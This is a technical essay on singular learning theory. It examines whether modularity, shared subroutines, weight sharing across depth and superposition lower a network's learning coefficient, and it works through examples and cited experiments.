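The modular solutions are also much rarer. C has 16 entries that can vary, but only four can be nonzero if the channels stay separate. With any smooth prior, Bayesian learning would put almost all its weight on solutions that mix the inputs.

### Where a link does cost something

A nonlinearity breaks this equivalence. Mixing neurons before a ReLU generally can't be undone after it, so modular and mixed solutions may not be in the same valley, and their coefficients may differ. A link between modules can also add a penalty that its own weight can't offset.

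As a small example with squares instead of ReLUs, let M₁ have two hidden variables, v = ax₁ + bx₁² and v′ = a′x₁ + b′x₁², and output their sum. The output fixes a + a′ and b + b′, so the four weights give two effective parameters. Now let M₂ add cv to its own output, where c is another weight. If the trained value of c is 0, c has to stay at 0, and the total number of effective parameters is three. If the trained value is 1, the output of M₂ fixes both ca and cb, so c can compensate for a change in the overall size of v but not in its shape, and the total is four.

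Without the squared terms, v has only a size. The totals are then two and two, so the link costs nothing.

This somewhat supports the interference argument in nonlinear networks, even when the connecting weights are free to vary. But the networks with c = 0 and c = 1 compute different functions. If the task requires v in the output of M₂, the modular network has a higher loss. On a fixed task, the modular network should be compared with a non-modular network that computes the same outputs, such as one where the effects of irrelevant inputs cancel. Bushnaq and colleagues have no theorem for that case. They accept that non-modular solutions may be far more numerous, and that the solution with the lowest loss and the lowest count may typically be non-modular, but they know of no compelling reason why non-modular networks should have an advantage.

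### Experiments on modularity

Modular tasks don't reliably produce modular networks. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. A network could solve this task perfectly with four separate channels, but the neurons in each layer did not fall into four groups with separate sources of input, either with ordinary training or with a penalty on squared weights. The same squared penalty produced dense wiring in a linear network that copied its inputs, as we would expect from the count of solutions above. A penalty on absolute weights made that linear network's wiring sparse, but still not modular.

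Modules did appear in the nonlinear networks when the noise added to each neuron during training grew with the neuron's activity. A penalty that multiplies each squared weight by the squared activation of the neuron it reads from had the same effect. Up to a constant, this penalty equals the average squared error in the next layer's preactivations when every weight changes independently by a small random percentage. Penalizing this kind of sharpness therefore led to modules, at least in networks with (leaky) ReLUs. A linear network trained with noise proportional to each neuron's activity stayed non-modular. Another linear network formed modules when the variance of the noise was proportional to activity and each training example had only one nonzero input.

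However, this measure of sharpness changes each weight by a few per cent, which leaves a zero weight at zero. It therefore does not test the between-module weights that Bushnaq and colleagues hold fixed. It also measures how steeply the error rises, which affects the constant in V(ε) more directly than the exponent. The same limits apply to a robustness test in which Qian and colleagues added noise in proportion to each neuron's activity. With enough training data, the more modular networks had a lower test loss than those trained with the squared-weight penalty. But scaling a neuron's activity is equivalent to scaling all its outgoing weights by the same factor, so zero weights again stay at zero.

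Older evidence concerns connection costs, which penalise networks for the number or length of their connections. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small networks to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of an eight-pixel retina. They ran 50 trials with a connection cost and 50 without, each for 25,000 generations. The median modularity score was 0.42 with the cost and 0.18 without it. The left and right inputs ended up in different modules in 56 per cent of the trials with the cost and in none of the trials without it. They also searched for the best-performing network at each combination of modularity and connection cost, and found perfect networks throughout the range, including many that were not modular, which suggests that selection for performance alone did little to favour modularity.

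More recently, *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) reported that modularity rose steadily with the strength of a penalty on long connections. These results establish that connection costs can produce modules, but the only direct statement about whether the resulting networks are more degenerate is informal. In a 2022 comment on johnswentworth's post about general-purpose search, Bushnaq wrote that connection costs "seem to lead to broader basins" in his group's experiments, adding "IIRC" (if I recall correctly). He also wrote that those experiments supported a link between modularity and broader basins, but he gave no numbers, network sizes or definition of breadth. His explanation was that parts which exchange less information tend to have fewer independent features, which would widen the basin according to the calculation in CallumMcDougall and colleagues. He guessed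 that a squared-weight penalty would also work as a connection cost, but that penalty produced no modules in the experiments of Qian and colleagues.

Other measurements are related to the claim but don't test it. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025), Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues trained networks with a loss that rewards non-interacting clusters. The resulting networks had smaller circuits but were no more specialised by task. A smaller circuit means that a task uses fewer parts of the network, but it doesn't show how many weights are free to change. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) estimates the LLC of networks built from low-rank matrices and fits a quadratic curve to its dependence on rank. Aoyagi's formula is also quadratic in rank when the hidden layer is just wide enough to allow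 that rank. But the experiment varies rank, and modularity can change while rank stays the same.

No controlled test of the claim appears to exist. Such a test would compare the LLCs of modular and non-modular networks with the same architecture, trained on the same task to the same loss. The four-function task of Qian and colleagues would suit this, since the choice of penalty determines whether modules form. The penalties pull the networks away from the minima of the ordinary loss, so the estimates should use the behavioural loss, which has a minimum at each trained network. The LLC should be estimated first with every weight free to vary, including the zero weights between modules, and then with those zero weights held fixed. If the modular networks had the lower LLC only in the second estimate, their advantage would come from leaving out the connecting weights.

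## Sharing a subroutine across tasks

The learning coefficients of separate modules add up, so if ten modules contain the same subroutine, its parameters count ten times toward the total. If the network instead runs the subroutine in one place, they might count only once. The size of the reduction depends on the weights that connect each task to the shared copy, and on whether the weights that the other nine copies would have used become free to vary.

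### When one copy takes fewer parameters

Suppose K tasks need the same subroutine, which has p effective parameters. If each task has a private copy and the copies don't interact,

λ = Kp/2

With a single shared copy, each task needs a connector: the weights that bring its input to the subroutine in the right form and carry the result to where the task uses it. Let a be the number of effective parameters in each connector. Then

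λ = (p + Ka)/2

and sharing gives the lower coefficient when

a < p(1 − 1/K)

A connector has to be less than half the size of the subroutine if two tasks share the subroutine, but it can be almost as large if a hundred do.

For p = 1,000 and K = 10, private copies give λ = 5,000. A shared copy gives λ = 1,000 when a = 100. When a = 950, it gives λ = 5,250, so sharing makes the network less degenerate. Shared and private copies give the same λ when a = 900.

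One copy of a subroutine can serve several tasks in two ways. If the tasks all need the same intermediate result, the subroutine computes it once and they all use it. If they need the same operation on different inputs, a feedforward network can use one copy only when the inputs arrive in separate forward passes, because each neuron has only one activation per pass.

### What happens to the spare weights

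The formula for the shared copy adds nothing for the weights of the nine missing copies, which is correct if the architecture doesn't contain those weights. But Bayesian learning chooses between solutions within one architecture, and an architecture with room for ten copies still contains the weights for the other nine when the network uses only one.

These weights need not be free. Suppose two tasks each triple their input, in a network with one shared weight s and two private weights r₁ and r₂:

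y₁ = (s + r₁)x₁

y₂ = (s + r₂)x₂

The shared solution has s = 3 and r₁ = r₂ = 0, and the private one has s = 0 and r₁ = r₂ = 3. The outputs depend only on the sums s + r₁ and s + r₂, so both solutions have two effective parameters. Sharing doesn't reduce that number here, because changing r₁ or r₂ alters an output even when both start at zero.

A spare neuron adds fewer effective parameters per weight than spare weights of this kind do. Take a linear neuron with input x, one incoming weight w and one outgoing weight v, and suppose the rest of the network cannot cancel its effect. The neuron adds vwx to an output that should not change, so if x has unit variance, it raises the loss by w²v². This is the cross-shaped loss from earlier, with λ = 1/2, so the two weights together count as one parameter.

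A spare linear neuron with one output contributes the same amount to λ however many inputs it has. With d uncorrelated inputs, the extra loss is v²(w₁² + … + w_d²), and λ is still 1/2 because when v is near zero, all the incoming weights can vary freely with little effect on the loss. With o outputs, the neuron adds min(d, o)/2 to λ, so more outputs can increase its contribution.

A ReLU neuron that never fires on the training data adds nothing to the exponent, because its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all free. If a single input ranges from −1 to 1, the neuron is silent when its bias is below −|w|, where w is its incoming weight. This holds for a quarter of the settings with w and the bias both between −1 and 1. With ten inputs that each cover the same range, the share falls to about one in 80 million. In that case, at a loss scale of ε = 10⁻⁶, far more of the low-loss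 volume has a neuron that still fires but has an outgoing weight near zero. The silent neuron has the lower exponent, but it accounts for more of the volume only at a much smaller ε.

The spare neurons can add considerably to the shared network's effective parameter count. Suppose the subroutine with p = 1,000 consists of 50 neurons, each with ten incoming and ten outgoing weights, and that their activation function is tanh, which is nearly linear around zero. Nine unused copies contain 450 neurons, which add at most ten effective parameters each, or 4,500 in total. They may add fewer, since spare neurons can cancel one another. With a = 100, the effective parameter count of the shared network rises from 2,000 to at most 6,500, still below the 10,000 of the private copies. But the connector size below which sharing is sure to give the lower count falls from 900 to 450.

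The private network can have unused weights too. If the architecture contains connectors from the other nine tasks to the first task's copy, they may have to stay at zero to avoid disturbing that copy, and so count as parameters. With a = 950, they could add as many as 8,550 to the private total, enough to reverse the earlier result. So the inequality is enough to compare the two networks only when the unused weights in both are free or absent.

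### Serving several tasks can remove freedom

The inequality also assumes that the shared copy is no more constrained than a private one. Let L₁ and L₂ be the losses of two tasks that use the same weights. If L₁ + L₂ is below ε, each loss is below ε. The low-loss region for the joint task therefore lies inside the region for each task alone, and its volume can't shrink more slowly than either of theirs:

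λ for both tasks ≥ the larger of λ₁ and λ₂

For example, suppose a subroutine computes ax and bx, and one task uses their sum. That task fixes only a + b, so λ is 1/2. If a second task also uses the sum, λ stays at 1/2, but if it uses the difference, λ rises to 1 because the two tasks together fix both weights.

A shared copy may therefore need more effective parameters than a private one. If it needs q, where q is at least p, sharing wins when

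a < p − q/K

again leaving out the spare weights. With p = 1,000 and K = 10, the limit is 900 when q = 1,000 and 600 when q = 4,000. When q reaches 10,000 there is no saving left, even with connectors that cost nothing. This happens when the tasks rely on entirely different parts of the subroutine, so that "the same subroutine" was only a loose description of what they need.

### A hub with many users

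The argument for modularity favours few links between parts of a network, but a shared subroutine is linked to every part that uses it. A change to the subroutine that is harmless to one of these parts may disrupt many others.

Under the rule that Bushnaq and colleagues propose for weak links, adding users of one variable raises the penalty much less than adding variables. At ε = 0.0001, a link of 0.1 has half the penalty of a link of 1, meaning that it removes half as many degrees of freedom. Suppose ten users each read the same variable through a link of 0.1 and send the result to separate outputs. The squared errors add up, so the ten links are equivalent to one of about 0.32, which has three quarters of the penalty of a link of 1. If all ten links affect the same output, their weights can add up to a single link of 1. But if the users read ten different variables, the total penalty is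 five times that of a link of 1.

On the input side, however, a hub that works on each user's data reads at least one variable from every user, so the number of constrained variables grows with the number of users, K. The two claims about degeneracy conflict most when the subroutine is small and its users exchange many variables with it. Both can hold for a large subroutine with a narrow interface, because sharing it avoids a lot of duplicated computation and adds few constraints.

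### Does training find shared solutions?

*How Can Knowledge of a Task's Modular Structure Improve Generalization* (Patil, Taylor and Dovrolis, 2025) compared dense networks with networks built to match the known structure of a task, including some that reuse the same module. Reuse significantly improved learning efficiency and generalisation, and helped when data were scarce. The experimenters built the reuse in, so these results don't show whether ordinary training would produce it.

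There is a theoretical reason to expect that it sometimes would. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies gated deep linear networks, in which switches open different paths for different inputs and each open path is linear. Its main example has M groups of input neurons and M groups of output neurons, and each of the M² tasks is to map one input group to one output group. A network can solve these tasks with a separate path for each or with one hidden layer that they all share.

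The shared path learns faster because every task that passes through it contributes to its gradient. If P tasks use the same hidden path, the equation for its middle layer contains a factor of P, and the equation for the input and output layers contains a factor of √P. With M = 10, these factors are 100 and 10 for a path shared by all 100 tasks. When a network has both shared and separate paths that can reduce the same error, the most widely shared path tends to reduce it first.

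Saxe and colleagues found that shared paths reliably dominated once training covered about 40 per cent of the input-output combinations. The networks could then perform combinations they had never seen. Experiments with transformed images gave a similar threshold, with 10,000 tasks based on MNIST's handwritten digits and 1,600 based on CIFAR-10. Networks formed a shared representation only when their initial weights were small, though those with large initial weights learned the trained combinations equally well. The experimenters also set the switches by hand, so the networks didn't have to learn the routing. The bias towards sharing comes from the speed of training and doesn't depend on λ, so it could favour a shared solution even where sharing doesn't lower λ.

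Networks that have to learn the routing themselves may not share subroutines at all. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to add each of two pairs of numbers modulo 100. Each pair had its own input and output neurons, but the feedforward network received one pair at a time, so it could have used the same hidden weights for both. After training, the experimenters froze the weights and searched for a small subset that was sufficient to add one pair. They then deleted that subset and tested the network on the other pair.

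The networks had learned two largely independent adders. Deleting the adder for one pair left accuracy on the other pair at 92 to 94 per cent on average in the feedforward network, and at 96 to 100 per cent in two versions of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. If both sums had used the same adder, deleting it should have ruined both. In another experiment, addition and multiplication used the same input and output neurons, and they shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the hidden ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. They suggest that routing is hard to learn because the same weights also have to transform the data.

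These results fit the inequality but don't test it. Separate inputs and outputs make the connectors large, and with only two tasks, the connectors have to be less than half the size of the adder for sharing to be favored. By Saxe and colleagues' account, two tasks also give a shared path much less of a head start than a hundred would. Nobody estimated λ for these networks, so we can't tell whether the shared adder had the higher λ, or had the lower one and training failed to find it.

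In grokking, a network memorises its training data and generalises only much later. Xu (2026) studied this in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* by training transformers of about 300,000 parameters on modular addition and multiplication, and in some runs also on x² + y². The tasks shared their inputs and every layer except the last. At the strongest weight decay, gradients from different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.24 to 0.38, compared with 0.77 to 0.84 for gradients from the same task. At half that weight decay, the similarity between tasks ranged from −0.17 to 0.18. So a weight change that helped one task helped the others somewhat at the stronger weight decay and hardly at all at the weaker one. Without weight decay, the networks never generalised.

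More direct evidence of reuse comes from the task x² + y², which equals (x + y)² − 2xy and so could build on both addition and multiplication. Xu (*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, 2026) identified the main directions in which training changed the attention weights, then measured which inputs were most sensitive to further changes in those directions. Training on all three tasks together made the sensitivity pattern for x² + y² more like the pattern for addition, which Xu takes as evidence that the tasks reuse the same functions. However, combinations of additive and multiplicative features explained only 16 per cent of the variance in the pattern for x² + y², and Xu presents the general principle as a conjecture. Two tasks can also have similar sensitivity patterns without using the same weights.

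### Shared circuits in language models

Every task in a language model uses the same vocabulary of tokens for input and output, which should keep connectors small. Researchers look for sharing by comparing the circuits for different tasks, where a circuit is the set of components that a model needs for a task. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a 2024 study of GPT-2 Medium found that the circuits for two tasks had 78 per cent of their attention heads in common. One task was to work out who receives something in a sentence about two people, and the other was to name the colour of an object in a list. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes work by Nainani and colleagues, who varied the prompts for the task about two people and found that the model reused the circuit with extra input connections. These connections resemble the connectors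 in the inequality.

Models also reuse many components when the same task is worded differently. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that two styles of prompt shared, on average, 73 per cent of a class of task-related attention heads. Similar tasks shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. But a head used in two tasks may produce different outputs in each, and would then not count as the same subroutine.

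Tasks can also overlap because the model gives its answers in the same way. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* found partial reuse between two tasks with yes-or-no answers, but could not separate shared processing of the evidence from shared processing of the answer. It warns against assuming that reuse will or won't occur in a new setting.

The amount of overlap also depends on the size of the components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits made of whole components overlapped even for unrelated tasks such as addition and ARC, a set of school science questions, but circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks. An attention head in GPT-2 Medium has about 260,000 weights, so two tasks can use the same head and still depend on different weights inside it. The saving in the inequality requires both tasks to use the same weights for the same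 computation, and a high percentage of shared heads doesn't establish that.

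## Program length, network depth and what reuse saves

A programmer who needs the same calculation in two places writes one function and calls it twice. The second call adds only one line, so reuse makes programs shorter. If short programs also need few effective parameters when a network implements them, reuse should lower λ wherever it occurs. johnswentworth relies on a similar link in arguing that training is more likely to find a policy that needs fewer parameters, because such a policy leaves more parameters free to vary and so takes up more volume.

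Ivan Vendrov rejected the argument in a comment on that post. He wrote that if so many parameters were free, people should be able to distil GPT-3, a large language model, into one 10 to 100 times smaller, but in practice performance dropped sharply beyond a factor of about two. He thought networks generalise because weight decay selects for small weights, not for short descriptions. Bushnaq replied that a basin with half its directions flat would already be very large, and that free directions may not line up with individual parameters, which would leave no parameters to delete. His reply answers the objection about distillation, but it doesn't show that short programs are the ones with free parameters.

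### Unused code and unused weights

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, considers a Bayesian learner that gives equal prior probability to every program of T bits, a bounded version of Solomonoff induction, which is Bayesian learning over all programs. If a function needs only K bits, the machine never uses the other T − K, so they can take any values. At least 2^(T−K) of the 2^T programs therefore compute the function. This is a share of at least 2^(−K), and each bit saved doubles that minimum.

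He derives a similar result for networks. For a parameter setting θ and a tolerance ε, let

C(θ, ε) = log₂ (volume of all allowed settings / volume of settings that match θ)

where a setting matches θ if its log-probabilities are within ε of θ's on every possible input. After n examples, with a uniform prior over a bounded region,

total error of the learner ≤ total error of θ + nε + C(θ, ε)

C replaces the program length K in the bound. The proof doesn't assume that the inputs all come from one distribution, so the bound also holds for inputs unlike the earlier ones. If a match only had to hold on average over the training data, C would grow like λ log₂(1/ε), by the volume formula. Requiring a match on every input makes C at least as large, and Bushnaq leaves open whether C then has its own exponent.

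The result is an upper bound on the learner's error. Connecting C to program length requires a further conjecture, that a learner over networks predicts as well as any program with limited time and memory, up to the program's length plus a fixed amount for building an interpreter into the weights. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures, since many of them can't run programs. Recurrent networks and transformers that write out intermediate steps can. He tried and failed to prove the conjecture for these transformers, and he hadn't tried to prove it for recurrent networks.

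The obstacle is the spare weights. A computer can skip unused code, but a network multiplies by every weight it has. The construction attempted in *From SLT to AIT* stores each bit of the program in one ReLU neuron. A very negative bias keeps an unused neuron's output at zero over a wide range of its other weights, but the proof needs those weights to be completely free. In the earlier example with ten inputs, only one setting in about 80 million kept a neuron's output at zero, so leaving one bit of code unused took 26 bits. Bushnaq's attempts all ended with a factor greater than one in front of the program's length.

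### Bounds for Turing machines

A theorem connects λ to program length, but it is about Turing machines. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a table with one row for each combination of current symbol and internal state. Each row gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) makes the table continuous by replacing each entry with a probability distribution. A universal machine, which can run any table, draws a new sample each time it looks up an entry.

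With N symbols and M states there are MN rows. Each row has N − 1 free numbers for the symbol, M − 1 for the next state and 2 for the direction, or M + N in total. Let c be the smallest number of rows that a machine needs to solve the task, counted as its symbols times its states. Then

λ ≤ ½ (M + N) c

Parameters in rows that the machine never uses can take any value, and each row in use contributes at most M + N effective parameters. With 10 symbols and 10 states, the table has 2,000 parameters. If the smallest solution uses 4 symbols and 3 states, it needs 12 rows, which contribute at most 240 effective parameters. λ is half the effective parameter count, so it is at most 120, compared with 1,000 for a regular model with 2,000 parameters.

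The theorem assumes a deterministic task, a uniform prior and a fixed number of steps. λ is the lowest coefficient of any solution, and the theorem gives only an upper bound on it. It guarantees that a short program has a fairly low coefficient, but a longer program may have a lower one. Clift and colleagues note that λ also depends on how a machine uses its symbols and states, whereas program length depends only on the number of each.

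The main example is a machine that accepts strings of As and Bs that contain an A. It has 30 parameters, so a regular model would have λ = 15. The solutions include a 14-dimensional family, so λ is at most 8, and rough sampling estimates ranged from 3.2 to 8.1.

Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, examine one solution to this task. They define g_i(x) as the number of ways a single misreading of table entry i changes the output on input x. A polynomial that behaves like the loss has a Hessian with entries 2 × the average over x of g_i(x)g_j(x), the same kind of Gram matrix as for neural networks. With six short inputs and two steps of running time, 24 of the 30 directions have no effect to second order because no single misreading in those directions changes the output. Two more have none because they combine entries whose effects cancel. The other four have positive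 curvature.

The same method shows why more code need not mean many more effective parameters. Suppose a machine still gives the right answer after any C misreadings, and only d_J of its parameters can vary. Murfet and Troiani prove that in this restricted model

λ_J ≤ d_J / (2(C + 1))

For example, let w be the probability of misreading a critical entry. The loss is about w², so the entry counts as one effective parameter. If three copies are stored, each is read once and the majority decides, the answer is wrong only if at least two are misread. The loss is then about (w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃)², where wᵢ is the probability of misreading copy i. The bound gives λ_J ≤ 3/4, which is exact here, so the three copies have a total of 1.5 effective parameters instead of 3. For any odd number k of copies, the total is 2k/(k + 1), which is always below 2.

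A single copy with the other two entries unused still has the lower effective parameter count, so voting doesn't make the longer program more degenerate in this example. But the program's length and its effective parameter count grow at very different rates. The calculation also assumes that the vote is free of errors. Murfet and Troiani restrict the theorem because an error in the machine's last step leaves no time to correct it, and they make no claim about λ when every entry can vary.

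The programming language matters too. Translating a program from one language to another adds at most a fixed length, that of an interpreter, but Murfet and Troiani know of no comparable theorem for λ. Clift and colleagues propose changing λ by giving the universal machine special states that each run a whole subroutine. A program could then call a subroutine without spelling out its steps. In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a critic and a defender of the theory agreed that λ and the length of the shortest program may measure different things.

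*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects the LLC to another kind of length, that of a two-part code, which first describes a model and then uses that model to describe the data. The paper proves that for some such code, the redundancy (the length beyond that of an ideal code) depends on the LLC as the data grow. This result does apply to neural networks, but the code describes a network's weights within a given architecture, so reusing a function shortens the description only if the architecture lets every use share the same weights.

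### The same step at two depths

A Turing machine uses the same table at every step, so a loop of a thousand steps needs no more parameters than a loop of ten. The bound in Clift and colleagues' theorem therefore already accounts for this reuse over time. If each of t steps had its own table, the same reasoning would give a bound t times as high.

A program can store a function once and call it again on its own result. In an ordinary feedforward network, each layer has its own weights and activations pass only forwards, so a network that needs the same operation at layers 3 and 7 has to store it twice. The inequality for sharing between tasks doesn't apply here, because it assumes that one copy can serve every use.

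Suppose a subroutine has p effective parameters and the network applies it at d successive layers. If an error in one copy can't offset an error in another, then

λ = dp/2 without weight sharing across depth

λ = p/2 with it

With p = 1,000 and d = 12, λ is 6,000 in the first case and 500 in the second. At equal loss, the free energies differ by 5,500 × log(1,000,000), or about 76,000, after a million data points.

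The saving shrinks or disappears when errors can offset each other. If the step is multiplication by a weight, two separate layers compute y = abx. The output depends only on the product ab, so two layers have one effective parameter, as they would if they shared a weight, and twelve separate layers would also have one. By Aoyagi's formula, a product of d invertible square matrices of equal size likewise has as many effective parameters as one such matrix.

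A nonlinear step is different. Let each layer turn its input z into z + wz², with w = a in the first layer and w = b in the second. The output is

y = x + (a + b)x² + 2abx³ + a²bx⁴

At a = b = 1, a small change in a adds a multiple of x² + 2x³ + 2x⁴, and a small change in b adds a multiple of x² + 2x³ + x⁴. With enough different inputs, neither change can undo the other, so the separate layers have two effective parameters and the shared layer has one. ReLU layers fall in between but close to this case. Twelve layers of ten neurons have 1,200 weights, ignoring biases. Rescaling the neurons between layers can leave the output unchanged, which removes 110 effective parameters and leaves at most 1,090, compared with at most 100 for one shared layer.

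The two separate layers have identical weights at a = b = 1 but still have two effective parameters, because either weight can change without the other. Bayesian learning within an ordinary network therefore does not favor repeating a step. The reduction from dp/2 to p/2 is a difference between two architectures, and the designer chooses the architecture before training.

The architecture affects how many parameters a solution needs. A network without weight sharing needs as many parameters to run one step twelve times as to run twelve different steps of the same size. With sharing, the repeated step takes p parameters, while twelve different steps have to fit into one block along with the weights that select among them. Sharing therefore favours algorithms that repeat the same step.

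A shared weight needs more precision because any error in it recurs at every use. If the errors from twelve uses add up in full, each weight has a twelfth of the tolerance. For 1,000 weights, this reduces the volume by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁷⁹. At ε = 10⁻⁶, storing 11,000 fewer parameters increases the volume by a factor of about 10³³⁰⁰⁰, so here the change in the exponent outweighs the change in the constant.

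### Running the same weights again

Several architectures can apply one set of weights repeatedly to its own results. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time with the same weights, passing a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A looped transformer sends its activations through the same block of layers several times before giving an answer. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights, but the whole stack runs again for each token, or unit of text. If the model writes out intermediate steps, it can apply the same layer again to its earlier results.

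The table gives the effective parameters for d steps in sequence, when errors in different copies don't offset each other. The letter a stands for the weights that turn a result into text and read it back.

| Architecture | When the same weights run again | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network, or transformer answering in one pass | Never within the pass | dp |
| Recurrent network | At the next item in the sequence | p |
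| Looped transformer | At the next turn of the loop | p |
| Transformer writing out its steps | At the next token | p + a |

These counts leave out the spare weights and assume that the same p parameters serve every step.

Vendrov rejected the argument from compactness but accepted another argument for search. He had previously argued that gradient descent doesn't select for search inside a network. After reading johnswentworth's post, he expected to see algorithms resembling A*, which finds a route by repeatedly extending the most promising partial route. He conceded that recursive structure further strengthens the bias towards such algorithms, but only in recurrent architectures, which excluded the transformers popular in 2022. Judging by the table, this is because a planner that splits a goal into subgoals needs the same planning step for each one, and a network without recurrence has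 to store that step again at every level.

Vendrov's restriction still holds within a single pass, but written-out reasoning removes much of it. A transformer can write down a subgoal and apply its planning weights to it in a later pass. It can also return to an unfinished goal by attending to where it wrote the goal, whereas a recurrent network has to keep every unfinished goal in a hidden state of fixed size.

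Written text also carries much less information than the hidden state. When a transformer processes a new token, each layer can use what the same layer received at earlier tokens, but a result from a high layer can reach a lower one only through the written token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold 64,000 bits. A transformer that searches by comparing many partial plans may therefore have to write most of them out, which increases *a* and reduces the saving.

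A transformer can also do several steps in each pass by storing several copies. With k copies, it needs kp effective parameters and d/k passes. For p = 1,000 and d = 12, one copy takes 1,000 parameters and twelve passes, while four copies take 4,000 parameters and three passes, not counting a. At equal loss, the lower λ favours the single copy. But λ doesn't measure computing time, and training may favour the four copies if it penalises long answers or if each written step adds a chance of error.

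## Superposition and computation spread over many components

The modules and subroutines described so far each have their own neurons and weights. In trained networks, though, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network uses overlapping directions to represent or compute more features than it has neurons. If every weight takes part in many computations, few weights may be free to vary, and it is unclear what counts as a module.

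### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to pass a list of features through a narrower layer and then recover it. Each feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list x by a matrix W and then by its transpose, adds a bias b and applies a ReLU:

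x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the vector that represents one feature in the hidden layer. With five features and two hidden neurons, all five vectors lie in a plane. If the features are usually active, the network represents the two most important ones with perpendicular vectors and does not represent the other three. If the features are rarely active, it can represent all five, with the vectors pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never represents more than two features.

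*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) gives the best pentagon for inputs with only one active feature. Each arrow has length 1.17 and each bias is −0.28. When a feature has the value 1, its own output is 1.37 − 0.28 = 1.09. The two neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees away, and their outputs are 0.42 − 0.28 = 0.14 when they should be zero. The two arrows on the far side receive negative sums, which the ReLU turns into zeros.

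This leakage between features is called interference. The bias removes it when the active feature's value is below about 0.67, but also erases any feature whose value is below about 0.21. This arrangement suits rarely active features because two of them are seldom active at the same time, so they seldom disturb each other.

### The learning coefficient of overlapping features

Chen and colleagues also give exact learning coefficients for a network with six features and two hidden neurons, which has 12 weights and 6 biases. A pentagon that leaves out one feature has λ = 7, and a hexagon that includes all six has λ = 8.5. The effective parameter counts, 2λ, are therefore 14 and 17 out of 18.

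In the hexagon, the only free direction is a rotation of the whole figure. The pentagon has three more, because the arrow and bias of the missing feature can vary as long as the arrow stays short and the bias stays negative. Storing the sixth feature takes three more effective parameters and reduces the loss from 0.069 to 0.048. The network can also keep the pentagon and always output the sixth feature's average value, 1/12. This gives a loss of 0.062 but uses 17 effective parameters, as many as the hexagon, because the sixth arrow must have length zero.

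Three features in the same plane are much less constrained. If their arrows are 120 degrees apart, all the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it. The network reproduces each feature exactly as long as the arrows have length 1 and the biases are zero. The angles between the arrows can vary freely while they stay above 90 degrees, so only the three lengths and three biases count as parameters. With six hidden neurons, six arrows can also all be more than 90 degrees apart, and then only the six lengths and six biases count.

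| Features | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 15 | 14 |
| 6 | 2 | 18 | 17 |
| 6 | 6 | 42 | 12 |

Storing six features in superposition in two hidden neurons takes more effective parameters than storing them in six, although the smaller network has fewer than half as many parameters. With only two neurons, the vectors for neighbouring features interfere, so the loss fixes the angles between them. The two networks have different architectures, so Bayesian learning does not select between them. Both networks only store features, whereas the claims about modules and subroutines concern computation.

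### Computing with overlapping features

Suppose a network receives 1,000 features that are each 0 or 1, with only a few equal to 1 for any input, and has to compute the AND of each of the 499,500 pairs. One neuron can compute one AND, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the obvious design uses one neuron per pair.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a construction that needs far fewer neurons. Each neuron adds up a random selection of features and subtracts 1, so its output is positive when at least two of those features are on. The AND of two features is the average output of all the neurons that take both as input.

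Suppose there are 31,250 neurons and each has a 4 per cent chance of reading any particular feature. About 50 neurons then read both features of any pair. If both features are on and no others are, all 50 neurons output 1. If one of the two is on along with a feature outside the pair, only the two or so neurons that also read the outside feature output 1, so the average over the 50 is about 0.04 when it should be 0. This design has a sixteenth as many neurons as the obvious one, and the advantage grows with the number of features.

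These errors would build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues add error-correction layers between the computing layers. They prove that a network of width d can then emulate a logic circuit of width about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem covers large networks with yes-or-no features that are rarely on, and it allows errors on a negligible fraction of inputs.

They also prove that in a wide enough layer with random weights, each of the ANDs is a weighted sum of the neurons. Researchers may therefore be able to read a feature from a network that never uses it.

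### How many circuits fit

*Circuits in Superposition*, a forum post, extends this work from logic gates to small neural networks packed into a larger one. It concludes that the number that fit depends on their total parameter count and not on how many neurons they have. Some of its mathematics was wrong, including the calculation of how errors spread over several layers, which a sequel, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, corrects. The sequel considers T circuits, each d neurons wide, in a network D neurons wide, with at most z of the circuits active on any input. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the largest number that fit is about

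T ≈ D² / (z²d²)

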